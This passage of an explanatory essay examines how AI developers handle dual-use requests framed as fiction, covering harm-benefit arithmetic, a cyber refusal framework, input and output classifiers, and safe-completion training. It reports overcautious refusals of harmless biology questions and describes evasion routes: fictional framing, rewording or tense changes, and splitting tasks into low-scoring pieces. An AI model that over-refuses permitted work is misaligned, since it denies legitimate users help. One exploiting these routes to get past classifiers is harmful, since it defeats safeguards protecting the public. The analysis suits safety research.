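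The model could instead give a general answer that keeps 80% of the value but only a tenth of the uplift. Honest senders then get about 8,000 units of value and the expected harm falls to 1,000, for a net gain of about 7,000. Refusing everyone nets zero, if we ignore the annoyance of being refused.

The best reply changes with the severity of the harm, even if nothing else does:

| Harm if the malicious sender succeeds | Full answer | General answer | Refusal | Best reply |
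|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9,899 | 7,989 | 0 | Full answer |
| 10 million | −1 | 6,999 | 0 | General answer |
| 1 billion | −990,001 | −92,001 | 0 | Refusal |

The full answer is best until the harm reaches about 2.2 million units, the general answer is best from there to about 80 million, and refusal is best above that. In the middle range, the expected harm of a full answer is between roughly a fifth of its total benefit and eight times that benefit.

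That range is wide only because the general answer in the example is a good one. If it kept half of the uplift instead of a tenth, it would be the best choice only when the expected harm was between 0.4 and 1.6 times the benefit. The range also narrows if the senders are mostly historians who need to know whether a procedure works. For them, a general answer that keeps a tenth of the uplift might keep only 20% of the value, and it would then be the best choice only when the expected harm was between about 0.9 and 2 times the benefit. A partial answer that keeps a larger share of the uplift than of the value is never the best choice.

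Nobody knows the inputs well. Developers can't count malicious senders who don't reveal themselves, and the results of even the large laboratory trial of novices were consistent with AI having either cut their success rate or doubled it. Estimates of severity are just as rough. If the number of malicious senders, the uplift and the severity could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected harm could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Developers therefore can't use the calculation to set a threshold for a real device anywhere near the boundary. It is more useful at the extremes. For example, the expected harm from a steam engine is so small that a thousandfold error wouldn't matter.

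Some people would also reject the arithmetic, because it lets small benefits to enough novelists outweigh a death. Others would give extra weight to irreversible harms, as Judge Warren did. Either view leads to a more cautious threshold than the table suggests.

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology requests at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined its classifiers. It narrowed the block in August 2026 but still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. Such a margin is reasonable when the inputs to the decision are poorly known and the worst outcome is very bad, but for lock-picking it would mostly inconvenience writers.

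### Irregular's framework for cyber requests

A developer can make these trade-offs explicit without exact numbers. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose rating each request on five parameters. Most of these researchers work at Irregular, which studies the security of AI systems. They developed the ratings with security experts, who wrote sample requests and looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different treatment. The table matches each parameter to the input it resembles in the worked example.

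| Parameter | What the experts rate | Nearest input in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Added chance of success |
| Technical Complexity | How much expertise the model's reply shows | Added chance of success |
| Offensive Risk | How much harm could follow if the user means to attack | Harm if the attempt succeeds |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the reply could improve someone's security | Value to each honest sender |
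| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users would send such a request | Number of honest senders |

Linder and colleagues add up the benefit across all users but judge the danger one reply at a time, without counting malicious senders, because a small fraction of cyberattacks causes most of the damage. They suggest that the frequency of illegitimate use could be added later. Technical Complexity counts toward both benefit and danger, since an expert-level reply can help an unskilled defender as well as an unskilled attacker.

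The contribution scale resembles the four levels of detail described earlier. Checking a program for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for security flaws contributes a little. Writing code to exploit the flaws contributes meaningfully, and finding and attacking targets is nearly all of the work.

The experts rated only the technical content and ignored what users said about their intentions. The paper shows why with two requests to collect passwords from a company's online storage and erase the records of doing so. The requests differed only in their introductions, yet three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the framework, reports that experts rated the contribution as meaningful, the risk as moderate, and both the defensive benefit and the legitimate frequency as low. Those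 ratings apply to both versions, and a fictional frame would not change them either.

The setting can still matter when it changes the substance of a request. In another pair, a user asks how to make a program start automatically, first on a Windows computer and then on a particular make of network device. Three older attack classifications treat the two requests as the same. The new ratings separate them because the Windows task is common, fairly easy and lower-risk, while the other is unusual and takes an expert.

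A developer has to choose a policy for turning the ratings into an answer. The strictest example in the paper allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. That policy would refuse even the Windows request, which the experts rated as quite common but of negligible defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues also sketch policies that use all five parameters, and they leave each organisation to choose according to its tolerance for risk. The advantage of using ratings is that outsiders can see which one led to a refusal and argue with it.

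The framework has two weaknesses that would also affect its use on technical designs for fiction. First, experts can disagree about a rating. They disagreed over whether one task needed one to three years of experience or three to ten, and they found legitimate frequency especially subjective. Second, the framework rates each request in isolation, so an attacker can split a job into pieces that each score low. Linder and colleagues say developers need other controls to catch this.

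Using the framework for novels would require a broader measure of benefit. Under the present definition, a convincing workshop scene would have negligible benefit because it doesn't improve anyone's computer security. A developer could instead rate how much the technical detail adds to what the user is trying to do. Details of the steam engine would then have moderate or high benefit and negligible risk. Details of the restricted device could benefit the novelist just as much, but the risk would be severe, and a procedure would contribute a great deal to it.

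### From a full answer to an open refusal

Linder and colleagues note that a model can give a partial reply instead of fully complying or refusing, which can reduce the risk and keep some of the value. A model can answer a novelist's request about the Roman workshop in five main ways, listed here from the most technical help to the least.

The model should answer the steam engine request in full. It can choose a type of engine, give its dimensions, explain how the smiths made the cylinder round, and mention what would probably go wrong first. If the request names the restricted device instead, an equally full answer would give a working design to everyone who sends that request, so the model should not provide one.

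The model can also explain the principle without giving the procedure. A novelist who wants only a paragraph about the engine may prefer this. For the restricted device, the model can usually name the general kind of effect involved, so that the characters sound like they understand their work. It should say less if the principle itself is the unpublished connection.

Often a scene depends more on how the device affects the characters than on how it is made. In the steam engine chapter, the floor might tremble, and the apprentices might have learned to shout over the noise. In the other chapter, the master smith might have sent his children to his brother's farm and begun sleeping with the workshop key around his neck. The second scene is frightening without any information about what is in the workshop. For many novelists, a reply like this would keep most of the value of a full answer while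 giving almost no uplift, but it would be nearly useless to a historian.

If the model can't tell what the novelist wants, it can ask whether the reader has to follow the invention or only believe that the smith could do it. OpenAI's rule against asking about intent to decide whether to refuse still makes sense here, so the model should use the question to choose a useful reply, not as a test the novelist can pass to get the procedure. With the steam engine, the model should normally just answer, since a wrong guess can be corrected in one more message. With the restricted device, a question can show that the novelist never wanted a procedure. But if the novelist has already said exactly what the scene needs, asking again only delays the reply.

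An open refusal is the last option, and it would be a mistake for the steam engine. It is appropriate for the restricted device when the novelist insists on the procedure or when every useful partial answer would reveal too much. Even then, the model can refuse one part and help with the rest of the chapter. It might say, "I'll leave out how the device is built, but I can write the argument between the smith and the magistrate." This tells the novelist what is missing without lecturing or revealing which technical detail is sensitive.

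Partial answers can add up over a conversation, so the model also has to consider what it has already given. If developers want models to give good partial answers, they have to reward those answers in training.

### Why a secretly wrong answer is dishonest

A model could also write a complete, confident procedure for the restricted device but include a deliberate error. This is tempting because it seems to give the novelist a convincing chapter while leaving a malicious sender with a device that fails.

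When a user asks for accurate detail, a model that only pretends to supply it deceives them. Anthropic's constitution treats giving a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. Claude may decline part of a task, and doesn't always have to explain why, but it should make clear that it isn't helping fully.

A hidden error can also do practical harm. The novelist may publish it and have engineers point it out, a teacher may pass it on to a class, and someone who builds from the design could be hurt. The error may not stop a capable malicious sender, who could correct it and use the rest of the design. If people learned that a model sometimes falsifies technical answers, they would have reason to doubt its honest ones, including its advice on keeping a boiler from bursting.

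A model can avoid the deception by inventing detail openly. It can tell the novelist that the mechanism is made up and wouldn't work, then write the scene with as much made-up jargon as the plot allows. The whole mechanism should be invented, though, because a real design with one part changed would still reveal the rest, even with a warning attached.

### Deciding by who asks

All these replies are for cases where the model knows nothing reliable about the sender. A developer that checks who people are and what work they do can let the model give some of them fuller answers. Linder and colleagues describe a range of checks, from basic registration to the kind of identity check banks run on customers.

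Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life science professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's most capable model for this work is available only to vetted organisations through its verification programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, so these professionals may find a model useless without verification.

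In the worked example, verification changes the share of senders who are malicious. If it reduced that share from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, a full answer would net about 9,000 units per 10,000 senders and a general answer about 7,900. The full answer would then be the better choice, even though its technical content is the same.

This calculation leaves out a drawback of vetting by profession. Vetting selects people with training, who may gain far more absolute uplift than novices, so each malicious person who gets through could be more dangerous. Being a scientist doesn't prove good intent either. Some of the users Anthropic has blocked over possible weapons work were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Verification works best when the developer also monitors how people use their access.

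Novelists gain little from these programmes because nobody licenses novelists. A publishing contract shows that someone writes books, but not that the next book needs a working procedure, and a first-time author won't have a contract. Hobbyists have a similar problem because they usually have no institution behind them. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, for example, describes a team plan for scientists that only principal investigators (the scientists who lead research groups) or their equivalents at academic and nonprofit research institutions can register for. They can then add the researchers in their labs, but a hobbyist with a good garage workshop has nobody to add them.

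Checking only identity would include more people. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic might ask individual users for government identification and biometric data in unspecified circumstances. This check could discourage some misuse and make it harder for banned users to return. But it would not show why a person wants a design, and a writer may not want to provide a face scan to research a chapter.

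Verification can make things slightly worse for people who remain unverified. Suppose half of the honest senders in the worked example move to a verified service and the malicious one stays on the public service. The benefit of a full answer on the public service falls to about 5,000 units while the expected harm stays at 10,000, which strengthens the case for withholding a full answer there. A general answer would still have a net benefit of about 3,000 units. It would be enough for most novelists, but not for a hobbyist who wants a working design.

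## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A well-chosen threshold helps only if the model applies it, and users can sometimes persuade a model not to. Developers therefore run classifiers alongside their most capable models. A classifier scores the text, and if the score is too high, the service stops the reply or sends the request to a weaker model. The classifier only applies a rule and takes no part in the conversation, so it has no story to continue. But classifiers also make mistakes, and on a public service even rare mistakes affect thousands of people.

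### From a written rule to a block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a classifier from rules written in ordinary language. The researchers call these rules a constitution, though it is a different document from the one that describes Claude's character. It lists both restricted and permitted content. In their chemical weapons example, the restricted content includes scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses the example of recipes for mustard gas, which are restricted, and recipes for mustard, which are permitted.

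The researchers then turn the rules into examples. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software translates and rewords these to produce more examples. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests from contractors and train a language model on the collection until it can score new text.

The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one. A classifier that had seen only weapons questions and small talk might learn to flag any mention of chemistry. Sharma and colleagues call permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal, and later developers have relied on them heavily. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier with about 1.26 million training and test examples, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless requests close to the edge of a rule, and the rest are harmless everyday requests.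 For the Roman workshop, a useful pair of examples would be two frightening chapters about the restricted device, one with a working procedure and one without. If frightening chapters appeared only among the harmful examples, the classifier could learn to flag frightening writing even when it contained no procedure.

The developer also has to choose a threshold for the score. Suppose the steam engine chapter scores 0.02, a frightening but vague chapter about the restricted device scores 0.4, and a chapter with a working procedure scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.3 blocks the last two, while a threshold of 0.6 blocks only the procedure. Anthropic's researchers often choose a refusal rate first, for example 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then set the threshold to match. This limits how often the classifier refuses ordinary users, but the share of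 dangerous requests that gets through then depends on how accurate the classifier is at that threshold.

A service can block a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model. If the classifier flags a novelist's request by mistake, the less capable model may still write a decent chapter, whereas a block leaves the novelist with nothing. Because false alarms do less harm with this fallback, the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging requests.

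### Reading the request, the answer or both

Screening the request is quick and can stop a dangerous answer before the model writes any of it. But the classifier has to predict what the answer would contain, and a fictional frame makes that harder. A harmless request can look dangerous, as when a novelist describes a terrified city and a deadly invention but wants only a scene about a smith's marriage. A request that is nearly all story may also lead to an answer that is mostly engineering.

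A classifier that screens the answer doesn't have to guess from the request what the model will write. It can read the technical content and judge whether it amounts to a principle, a design or a procedure. Screening the answer also protects good partial answers. If the model responds to an alarming request with a scene about a trembling floor and a nervous apprentice, the answer contains nothing to flag. A classifier that saw only the request might have blocked that scene before the model wrote it.

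An answer can be hard to interpret without its question, though. "Bronze, about as thick as your thumb" is harmless if the question was about a steam boiler, but might not be if it was about the restricted device. Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the second did not receive the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first, then the answer alongside it as the model writes.

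Researchers compared the two designs by paying people to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them. Testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. This drop could be luck, because at the older rate testers would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts. The two designs also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

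Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also support screening both prompts and answers. On a deliberately difficult set of biology conversations, the company's monitor caught 87.7% of dangerous cases from the prompts, 89.7% from the answers and 94.8% overall. If the prompt and answer checks made unrelated mistakes on the same conversations, together they would catch nearly 99%. They probably miss some of the same cases, which limits the benefit of using both.

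### Judging an answer before it is finished

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, and they can't take back words the user has already read. The classifier therefore has to screen unfinished text. Stories make this hard because a chapter can be harmless for two pages and then turn into instructions.

Training makes the problem worse, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. If two chapters have the same opening, but one ends in a dangerous procedure and the other in a quarrel, standard training would push the score for the opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

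Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They made them for a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text. The first change averages the probe's raw score *z* over the latest 16 tokens (words or pieces of words):

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single alarming word in a chapter is then much less likely to set off the classifier. The second change gives each position *t* in the text its own weight in training:

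*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

The sum runs over all positions in the text. If the averaged score is −4 in the opening and +4 in the procedure, each position in the procedure counts about 3,000 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless without penalty, as long as its score rises when the procedure begins. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless chapter also gets a large weight, so training penalises it heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm ends the reply in live use.

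### Refusals and computing cost

The 2025 classifiers stopped most attacks but increased computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and 86% succeeded against the model alone, compared with 4.4% when classifiers guarded it. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants still got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged to be universal.

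The 2026 successor saves money by working in two stages. A probe screens every exchange with almost no extra computation, because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two. Anthropic tested this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would mean 500 refusals in a million requests. When the probe escalates a harmless exchange, the result is usually a little extra computing and no refusal.

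The table shows how Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs, with the extra computing cost of the older one set to 100.

| Design | Extra computing cost | Real requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
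| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as Claude Opus 4 and reduces refusals by 87%. The saving in computing is impressive, but the 87% is less so because it compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, which came from that small sample. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

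An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get refused. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. A scientist or a novelist writing a medical thriller could have several harmless requests flagged in a week, while someone asking for recipes may never have one flagged. None of these rates is broken down by whether the request was for fiction.

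### Checking the topic first

OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first sorts conversations by subject. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or computer security. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner compares the content with a detailed list of threats and blocks anything high-risk. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read their internal activity. When one of these detects a likely problem, the reply pauses while a separate check determines whether it should continue.

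This arrangement should suit fiction. A novel about an epidemic will constantly trigger the topic classifier, but this does the author no harm if the safety reasoner then correctly identifies the chapter as containing no usable method. The reasoner has to do this well because the topic classifier does not distinguish a hospital drama from a laboratory manual. The figures quoted earlier for the GPT-5.6 monitor measure only recall, the share of dangerous items it catches, and not how many harmless conversations it blocks.

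SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, tests models for both kinds of error by giving them a mix of harmless and dangerous biology requests. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% and answered 99% of the safe ones. OpenAI kept the same monitoring design for its next flagship. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. It answered about half as many dangerous requests as its predecessor but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. The test covers the model and its safeguards together, so the classifiers may not be responsible for the whole change.

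### Supplying the policy at the time of use

A classifier trained on examples learns the rules only indirectly, from what the dangerous examples have in common, so a developer who changes the rules has to retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented an alternative, a pair of downloadable models that take a written policy and the text to judge. Each model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI's own safety reasoner uses the same approach.

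A website for novelists could give such a model a policy that tells it to ignore the plot and judge only whether a reader could follow the technical content. If the policy blocked too many harmless chapters, the site could revise the wording the same day. The model's reasoning would help an editor see why a chapter failed, though OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material.

Accuracy is a weakness. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model applied several policies to a text at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, and OpenAI's internal reasoner did so for 52.2%. This scoring is strict, because with ten policies, a model that was right about each one 93% of the time could still fail on half the texts. Even so, OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands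 of good examples can do better.

Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning, which is why it runs a lighter topic classifier first. A trained classifier is probably the better choice for a rule that rarely changes and covers a very dangerous subject. A model that reads the policy suits rules that a service is still working out, which include most rules about fiction.

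### Why most alarms are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

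Only 95 of roughly 5,095 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. In general, if a share *b* of requests is dangerous and the classifier catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching every dangerous request would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% instead would raise it to 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

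Adding a second, slower classifier reduces false alarms. If it reviews the 5,095 flagged requests, confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones, about 90 true alarms and 500 false ones remain. However, the number of dangerous requests that get through rises from five to about ten.

A single flag is poor evidence against the user who triggered it. OpenAI reviews accounts more closely once they reach a set level of risk, which is more sensible than acting on one flag. But repeated flags can also mislead, because they aren't independent. A novelist who spends a month on a book about an epidemic may be wrongly flagged every day for the same reason.

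False alarms are also spread unevenly among users. If all 5,000 came from 20,000 people asking one harmless biology question each, a quarter of those people would be flagged, though the false-alarm rate for the whole service would still be 0.5%.

### The Fable 5 biology classifiers

Anthropic used classifiers to block almost all biology requests when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the classifiers also covered chemistry, computer security and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and left more than 95% of sessions unaffected, but people with biology questions were affected more often. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the blocking became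 a running joke.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Raising the threshold would have been the simplest remedy, but it would also have let more dangerous requests through. Retraining can separate requests that used to score alike. For example, a question about a blood test might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 while a question about modifying a virus stays at 0.9, so the same threshold would now block only the virus question.

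On August 7, Anthropic announced that in its testing the change had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reached Fable 5, and health workers got more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Since those areas stayed blocked, most of the fallbacks at launch must have come from more ordinary questions. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not say in the announcement how many it misses.

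A novelist would notice the difference in a hospital scene where a doctor explains a test result to a frightened patient. A scene that depends on how a virologist does an experiment would probably still go to the weaker model, but that model can write the scene well enough for most novels.

### Fable 5.1 and a refused laboratory question

The biology classifiers changed little with the next release. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeats the 85% figure, this time for harmless requests about basic biology and medicine, and says that life sciences research and development still goes to the Opus models.

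The larger change was in computer security, where users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a looser rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them, so a fall in blocked requests isn't enough to show that a classifier has become more accurate. Anthropic also kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and its security classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

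Some researchers found the weaker models restrictive too. The September 24, 2026 post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im) describes how Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to explain a laboratory method for finding microbes in patients' samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, marked the answers between 60% and 85% and gave two of the downloadable models the top mark.

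Opus 5.5's refusal protected very little, since anyone could get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents, but one question graded by one expert isn't enough to tell how often the model refuses harmless work. Constantinides also found earlier Opus models erratic. In one week, Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses, which suggests that its safeguards were responding to something other than danger.

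The refusal also shows a limit of fallback. Opus 5.5 displayed a notice that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable than earlier Opus models. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is safe only while that model can't give much uplift. Once the fallback model is capable enough to need strict classifiers of its own, the developer has to keep an older model available or let more false alarms end in a refusal.

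## Training models to make the judgment

A classifier can block a dangerous reply but can't write a useful replacement. To give a novelist a good scene about the restricted device without a procedure for building it, the main model has to work out which part of the request it can fulfil. Developers try to teach this in training, though for years they taught a cruder choice between complying and refusing.

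### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers train a model to answer in full when a request looks safe and to decline when it looks unsafe. OpenAI relied on this method until it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. That month, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explained why the company was replacing it. Refusal training works well against openly malicious requests, but it teaches a model when to refuse without teaching it what makes an answer unsafe.

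The OpenAI researchers gave the company's older model o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but one seemed slightly more malicious. o3 refused that one and answered the other with a full specification. The model was judging the user's intent, which the question didn't reveal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account, notes that the user could be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives.

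A fictional frame makes intent even harder to judge because it provides a believable good reason for asking. A request for the restricted device might mention a smith, a magistrate and a publisher's deadline, and contain nothing malicious. A model that has learned to look for malice could write out the whole procedure. It could also refuse a harmless chapter because the villain talks like a murderer. Researchers have also found that refusals can weaken when someone merely rewords a request, for example by changing the tense.

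Refusal training is particularly difficult for dual-use subjects such as virology. If a model can only answer or refuse, its developer has to make it refuse nearly every question about viruses or accept that some answers will go too far.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. It has two stages.

The first stage trains a new model on worked examples. To make each example, researchers take a request and attach the company's policy for that kind of content, with an instruction to consult it. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, then produces its reasoning and a reply. Another model checks the reply against the policy and discards it if it is unsafe. The researchers then remove the policy from the request and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and reply, so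 it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory.

This procedure comes from deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models. In that method, the reasoning ended in a decision to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training adds a middle option, so the model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a brief reason and alternatives.

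The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, other models score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One scoring model rates safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Borderline violations fall in between. The other rates helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering good alternatives. The reward for reply *i* is the product of the two scores:

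*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ

The table applies the formula to the novelist's two requests, with invented scores. Each cell shows helpfulness times safety.

| Reply | Steam engine | Restricted device |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 |
| Partial answer with some borderline details | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Partial answer without them | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 |
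| Bare refusal | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 |

A full answer gets the highest reward for the steam engine and none for the restricted device, however well the model writes it. For the device, the highest reward goes to a partial answer that leaves out the borderline details, because they would reduce safety more than they would increase helpfulness. A bare refusal is completely safe but gets very little reward, so training discourages it in both cases.

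Multiplying the scores works better than adding them. If OpenAI added them, a full procedure for the restricted device would score 1.0 and a bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor the refusal.

The formula sets an absolute limit only when *s* is zero, though. If the safety model rated the borderline details at 0.8 instead of 0.6, that reply would earn 0.64 and beat the clean one. The result therefore depends on accurate scoring, and fiction is hard to judge for the scorer as well as for the model it trains. A safety model that rated a working procedure as harmless background detail would reward the procedure. The formula also has no separate term for honesty. A procedure with a hidden mistake might score high on helpfulness because the helpfulness model failed to detect the mistake, and high on safety because the safety model detected it, so developers need scoring that penalises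 the deception.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The model previously had to decide whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to seeking them. It now considers whether its reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which is close to assessing uplift. The new policy covers troubleshooting and ideas as well as procedures, so it can also apply to recombination. The model still refuses when the user states a harmful purpose.

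### Results against refusal training

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, generated four replies to each, and had a reasoning model grade the replies. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe replies scored slightly higher for harmless and dual-use requests and more than a point higher for malicious ones.

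Much of that last gain could come from replacing curt refusals with informative ones, because a bare refusal scores 1 on OpenAI's scale and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. The gain on dual-use requests was smaller but more relevant to novelists.

The researchers also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table also compares o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

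| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that reviewers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Comparing the two experimental versions gives cleaner evidence than comparing GPT-5 with o3, which differ in much more than their safety training. The experimental versions differed slightly in safety and greatly in helpfulness. The share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, also fell by a third.

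On 620 requests related to biological risk, the two experimental versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. Mistakes tended to be less serious too. When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer to one of these requests, graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3.

On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version gave unsafe replies slightly more often than the refusal version, likely because a model that tries to say something useful has more chances to say too much. The researchers think these failures were probably minor.

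The results don't show how either kind of training handles fiction, because Yuan and colleagues grouped requests by subject and apparent intent, not by how they were framed. The closest example they give is a request for a historical account of a bomb recipe, which they classify as dual-use. They also warn that judgments of intent are partly subjective, and that their grader tended to label doubtful requests as malicious.

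Partial answers can still disappoint honest users. GPT-5 declined to give any numbers for the fireworks question. It suggested consulting safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. A professional would probably know this already. A partial answer might serve a novelist better, because the model can offer a scene instead of numbers.

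### Rules, reasons and unfamiliar frames

Developers can train a model on only a limited number of requests, and users will think of framings that the training examples didn't include. The training therefore has to generalise, which means improving the model's behaviour in situations unlike the examples. The model needs to learn, for instance, that a working procedure is just as dangerous in a play or a museum display as in a novel.

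Deliberative alignment gives some reason to expect this, because a written policy applies to requests that nobody anticipated. But o3 had already been trained this way when it answered the fireworks question. In the reasoning published by Yuan and colleagues, o3 cites the policy when it refuses one version of the question, but treats the version it answers as a design calculation. Training on a policy evidently doesn't help if nothing prompts the model to apply it. A convincing frame could likewise make a request for a restricted device look like a writing task, though this is an inference from a single example.

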